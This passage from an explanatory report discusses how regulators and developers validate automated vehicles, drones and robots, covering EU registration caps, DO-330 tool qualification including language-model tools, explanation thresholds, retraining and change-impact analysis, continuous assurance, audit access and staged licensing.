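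The best argument for the EU regime is that it limits harm while evidence accumulates. No affordable test could establish the death rate before deployment, and waiting does harm if the new cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. Real traffic also shows how often each disturbance occurs. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* supports a similar strategy for complex automated systems, with criteria for when to deploy them and continuous assurance that keeps the risk acceptable while reducing uncertainty.

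A cap on registrations makes this argument stronger. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the EU scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. If 1,500 cars each drive ten hours a day, they cover about 5.5 million hours a year. At the suggested target, they would cause 0.55 deaths on average. A type ten times as dangerous would cause 5.5, and the chance of a year without any would be only 0.4%, so regulators would almost certainly notice a problem. A type twice as dangerous would still have a 33% chance of a year without a death.

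Counting deaths is therefore a slow and terrible way to find moderately unsafe cars. The recorded emergency manoeuvres are much more frequent and could give an earlier warning, but only if someone establishes how they relate to serious crashes.

The March 2026 amendment lifted the cap for automated parking. This seems reasonable, since the cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour while parking themselves and must avoid hitting anything in their path. Lifting it for robotaxis would be a much larger step. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that was twice as dangerous as the target would cause about 73 deaths a year. Regulators would have enough data to recognise the problem within months, but about six people would die each month until then.

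## Where validation practice falls short of the standards

Aviation and road authorities both expect evidence that an outsider can check. It is hard to find out how often developers provide it, because they keep much of their validation work confidential.

### Evidence on current practice

For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed engineers and researchers from several industries between April and June 2019. Of the 41 people who answered the question about certification, 24% said their system had gone through it.

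The figure is a poor guide to the industry as a whole. It represents about ten people, and even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 40%. The sample wasn't random, because the team invited its own contacts, members of mailing lists and more than 300 research-paper authors. About 40% of respondents worked in the space industry and only 9% in the car industry.

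Some of the 41 respondents may never have worked on an autonomous system, because the survey was also open to people who use models to design conventional software. Respondents who reported a certification cited NASA standards, a security guide or internal standards, so some of the systems may have passed only an organisation's own review. Some systems, such as research prototypes, may not need certification.

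The answers about testing are more worrying. Only 56% of 36 people said they had checked safety, and 11% said they had checked security. Yet in answer to an earlier question, 45% of 97 people said a failure of their system could be catastrophic or hazardous.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare 11 case studies from a workshop held in June 2024. Four of them involve especially harsh or dangerous settings:

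| System | Evidence so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that grasps space debris | Formal requirements, proofs, monitors, tests with deliberate faults | A way to assure software after it has been built, and results that carry over from simulation to hardware |
| Drone that inspects mines | Evidence for a safety case, tests in realistic settings | Stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions |
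| Robot that inspects nuclear sites | Monitoring, backup systems, separation of control and safety systems | A demonstration that the assurance is good enough for nuclear use |
| French Army robots that work with human crews | Preliminary results from test scenarios | A decision on which tasks the robots do alone, and guarantees for key behaviours, such as turning back after losing contact |

The debris project had 20 requirements, and its monitors detected the faults that researchers inserted. But some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the real hardware's limits. These cases suggest that a project can apply several good verification methods and still lack the evidence to justify deployment. The workshop used them to prompt discussion, so they don't show how common such problems are.

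Six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would need at another workshop, in September 2024. They covered workplace safety, nuclear power, rail, shipping, the environment and aviation. According to Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, the evidence they expected for inspection robots included:

- results from simulation, physical tests and real-world trials
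- a safety case that begins early in the design and states its assumptions
- proof that human operators can intervene
- tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI
- evidence that the robot can recover from malfunctions

The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's function. The workshop report keeps the answers anonymous, so readers can't tell which body asked for what. It also doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

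### When a tool replaces a check

If a testing tool has a bug that hides half the failures, engineers may approve a system they should have rejected. In aviation, developers therefore have to qualify a tool if they use it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output, according to Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools. Qualification means showing that the tool is trustworthy for that use.

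The procedure is in DO-330, which the FAA recognises in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. TQL-1 is the strictest. LDRA, which sells testing software, gives the levels as follows:

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
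| 1: The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: The tool could miss an error, and developers use its output to justify reducing other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: The tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose engineers have a tool that looks for rules describing the failures of the runway network, and the network is at Level C. What they have to do depends on how they use the tool:

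- If they treat its rules as hints and still carry out every required check, they don't need to qualify it.
- If it replaces a required review of the failed tests, criterion 3 applies, and the tool needs TQL-5.
- If it finds failures only on wet runways, and the engineers therefore cut the robustness tests for dry ones, criterion 2 applies. This also means TQL-5, but it would mean TQL-4 at Level B.
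- If they load a rule directly into the aircraft as a monitor, criterion 1 applies, and the tool needs TQL-3. They can avoid this by verifying the rule as they would verify software written by hand.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that reads test logs and sorts real faults from false alarms. If engineers check every verdict, the model needs no qualification. If a "false alarm" verdict closes a required investigation without further checks, the model could miss an error, so at least criterion 3 applies.

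Even TQL-5 could be difficult for a language model to meet. The developer would have to define what the model must detect and show that the model detects it. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would require the model to find all of about 3,000 independent planted faults. If the supplier then updated the model, those results would no longer be enough.

There is little experience to draw on. According to NASA, developers had rarely qualified even formal methods tools, whose results have a precise mathematical meaning. NASA therefore commissioned a study from 2014 to 2016 that simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still lists tool qualification as a subject that needs research. AdaCore, another toolmaker, points out that each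 industry outside aviation has to decide whether to adopt DO-330 and define its own criteria.

If the tool isn't qualified, a developer can't count its unchecked output as a required check and may have to repeat months of analysis by other means. One possible remedy is to check each result instead of qualifying the complicated tool that produced it. Wagner and Cofer investigated model checkers that write out a proof for a separate program to check, so the developer would need to qualify only that program. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for language models, where the model proposes an answer and an independent tool accepts or rejects it.

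Engineers can check an unqualified tool's output more easily when it reports a problem than when it rules one out. If the tool reports that the network fails on wet runways in low sun, engineers can test the claim with a thousand new simulations. If it reports that there are no other groups of failures, they would have to repeat the whole search to check. An unqualified tool is therefore more useful for adding tests than for justifying their removal.

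### How good an explanation has to be

The aviation and road rules described so far don't set a minimum for how faithful, complete or understandable an explanation must be. EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 call for documented methods, monitoring and records, but not for a faithfulness score. The 2025 presentation on ED-324 refers to thresholds for model performance, not for explanations. In the EU, a car's safety argument must be "understandable and logical", but the authority decides what that means. The published summaries of the newest texts, including the UN rules of June 2026, mention no minimum for explanations either.

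Farrell and colleagues describe a partial exception, LENS, which is a research framework rather than a standard. It rates autonomous systems on eight capabilities, including explainability. The explainability rating reflects how well a system can make its decisions comprehensible to people, not whether its explanations are true. Farrell and colleagues also note that explainability, transparency and interpretability have no universally accepted definitions. Committees would have to agree on what to measure before they could set a minimum.

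In the meantime, developers can choose both the test and the pass mark. A lenient check would have passed both the faulty explanation of the motorcycle photo and the compromised model in the experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues. An assessor who thinks a pass mark is too lenient has no agreed value to cite.

A single threshold for all explanations would probably be a mistake, because they serve different purposes. An authority could instead work out the threshold from the decision that the explanation supports. Suppose it wants to exclude the conditions in a failure description from the ODD. Let $P$ be the failure rate before the restriction, $q$ the share of turns that the restriction excludes, and $T$ the highest acceptable failure rate. The rule's coverage $c$ must then satisfy

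$$\frac{P(1-c)}{1-q} \le T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge 1 - \frac{T(1-q)}{P}.$$

In the earlier example, a car failed in 100 of every million turns, and heavy rain accounted for 5% of turns and 80% of failures. If the authority accepts 25 failures per million, the rule needs a coverage of at least 76%, so "heavy rain" is good enough. If it accepts only 10, the rule needs about 90%, which "heavy rain" doesn't reach. Low precision would make the car less useful but not more dangerous, so the authority doesn't need to set a minimum precision.

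An explanation of a single crash needs a different test, such as whether it correctly predicts what happens when engineers change the scene. If its predictions are right in all of 299 independent reruns, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it is wrong in less than 1% of similar reruns. The authority would need a trial with real reviewers to find out whether people understand an explanation, because reviewers often misjudge material they find clear.

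### When an update makes evidence out of date

If a developer changes airborne software that the FAA has already approved, the FAA calls for a change-impact analysis. The developer works out what has changed, what else the change affects and which tests to repeat, then runs those tests and summarises the analysis in the certification documents.

FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) lists what the analysis should consider, including tools, hardware, configuration data and the test environment as well as the code and requirements. A new compiler can therefore require new tests even if the code hasn't changed. The list doesn't mention training data, so developers of learned components would have to add it.

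Engineers can trace a changed line of conventional code to the tests that depend on it, but a retrained network has no such links. The analysis can still show that the brakes are unaffected, but the developer has little basis for skipping any tests of the network itself.

The 2019 survey suggests that many developers don't carefully check material they reuse in a new project. Of 33 people, 19% said they had specifically verified reused items such as code, data and models, while 56% said they had not. A quarter of 32 people reported bugs caused by reuse, such as version conflicts.

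Failure descriptions can become dangerously out of date when a system is retrained. Suppose an authority bans a car from driving in heavy rain because most of its failures happen then. The developer retrains the network on rainy images, and the new version fails mostly at dusk. Unless someone repeats the failure search, the permit will still ban driving in heavy rain but allow it at dusk, when most failures now happen.

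Continuous assurance is a proposed remedy that keeps the safety argument connected to current evidence throughout the system's life. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, design such a framework around a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store:

1. Before deployment, engineers link each claim to its evidence and estimate how much work it would take to produce that evidence again.
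2. During operation, monitors watch the assumptions behind the claims. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops too low, the claim is open again.
3. After a change, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They produce new evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking into account the cost and how important each claim is for safety.

If engineers retrained the turning car's motorcycle detector, the sorting might look like this:

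| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within 20 metres on a dry road | Valid | Retraining doesn't affect the brakes |
| The detector finds 99.9% of motorcycles within 80 metres | Invalid until retested | The test results belong to the old network |
| Most failures involve a low sun | Uncertain | The new network may fail in other conditions |
| The simulated camera images are realistic enough | Uncertain | The new network may react to flaws in the images that the old one ignored |

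Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase, and their example has no learned components. Their software reruns a model checker whenever engineers save the file that lists the required properties, then redraws the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool and add most of the labels by hand.

An up-to-date argument can also preserve a bad requirement. One property requires the robot to stop completely in its emergency mode, which starts when radiation becomes critical. A model checker can confirm that the modelled robot stops, but it cannot show whether it is wise to leave the robot in a highly radioactive place where someone may have to retrieve it. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same mode as an "immediate withdrawal", and rerunning the proof would not reveal the contradiction.

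Zheng and colleagues want to reduce retesting by giving each component a contract that states the conditions the component needs and what it guarantees in return. If a new version still meets the contract, and the information it passes on keeps the same meaning, engineers may not have to verify the whole system again.

The contract has to cover everything that other components rely on. Suppose the old and new detectors each miss one motorcycle in 10,000, as the contract allows. The old detector's misses are spread across all conditions, but the new one's occur mostly in low sun, which also blinds the backup system. The new detector still meets the contract, but both systems now miss the same motorcycle far more often. To prevent this, the contract would have to limit misses in each condition or misses that coincide with the backup's.

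Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change. They also argue that a change in operating conditions doesn't necessarily make a system unsafe and may only require engineers to recalibrate a warning threshold.

### What an authority needs to repeat the analysis

The FAA's software guidance allows it to ask an applicant for the development records, the tool qualification data and any other data needed to show compliance, but even with these data it may not be able to repeat the analysis. In the EU, a car manufacturer may keep its detailed safety analysis on its own premises, and the data that cars must record don't include camera images.

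To check a failure description or an explanation independently, an authority would need:

- the exact software version, so that it can test inputs the developer didn't choose
- the logs, including sensor data, so that it can replay failures
- the simulator, with its traffic model, settings and random seeds, so that it can repeat runs and create new ones
- people who can write the requirement as a formula, run the simulations and recognise a misleading result

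Without these, the authority has to rely on the developer's account of the evidence. Even full access to the logs helps only if someone recorded the right information. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) give an example from the Boeing 787 in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*. The plane's developers built a test for misaligned transponder data packets into the software that handled them. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

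An authority can check a developer's simulation results by rerunning a random sample. Suppose a developer reports 3 million clean simulations and the authority reruns 3,000 of them. If at least one in 1,000 of the original results was wrong or impossible to reproduce, the authority has about a 95% chance of finding a discrepancy. At five minutes per run, the check would take 250 hours of computing, or about ten days on one machine.

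This audit would show whether the records are accurate, but not whether the traffic model is realistic or the developer chose the right scenarios. To check those, the authority's staff would have to design some tests themselves. Smaller authorities could share a laboratory or use an outside technical service, as type-approval authorities often do. If developers worry about trade secrets, the authority could run its tests on their premises, provided it controls the inputs and can confirm the software version.

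### Licensing in stages

An authority could also begin with a narrow permit and widen it as evidence accumulates. Tate and colleagues proposed this for military systems, using the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong winds push the drone off course and make it misjudge its speed, which can cause collisions near trees, buildings and power lines. It could receive its licences in this order:

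1. light winds over flat terrain
2. either stronger winds or terrain with obstacles, but not both
3. general operations

The approach puts a useful system into service earlier, and each stage provides data for the next. Tate and colleagues suggest learning more from each flight by scoring the drone's behaviour against a model of what it should do. If the drone planned to pass a pole at five metres but passed it at one, the low score is a warning even though the flight ended safely.

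The main difficulty is deciding when there is enough evidence, which Tate and colleagues call a core challenge. Suppose the drone completes 3,000 flights in light winds without a collision. This supports a collision rate below 1 in 1,000 flights, but only in light winds. The authority has to base the next licence partly on simulations and supervised tests in stronger winds.

The last step is the hardest because the second stage avoids the most dangerous combination of conditions. If strong winds push a drone off course over flat ground, it has nothing to hit, and in calm air it stays on course among buildings. Success in both situations doesn't show that the drone can fly safely among buildings in strong winds.

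Early flights can still test the predictions behind the safety case. If the simulator predicted 20 emergency manoeuvres in 1,000 flights and the drone made 60, the authority has a good reason to delay the next licence. If the prediction was accurate, the authority can trust the simulator somewhat more, though mainly for conditions like those of the early flights.

The authority would also need to work more closely with the developer than is usual today. Tate wrote in 2019 that the approach would require defence organisations to stop treating development tests, acceptance tests and checks after deployment as separate activities. He expected this to be a major cultural and organisational challenge.

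After an upgrade, the authority also has to decide how much of the earlier flight record still applies to the new version. Tate and colleagues recommend repeating tests before renewing the licence. If the upgraded drone is dependable in fewer conditions than the earlier version, the authority can narrow the licence or, where possible, have the operator return to that version.
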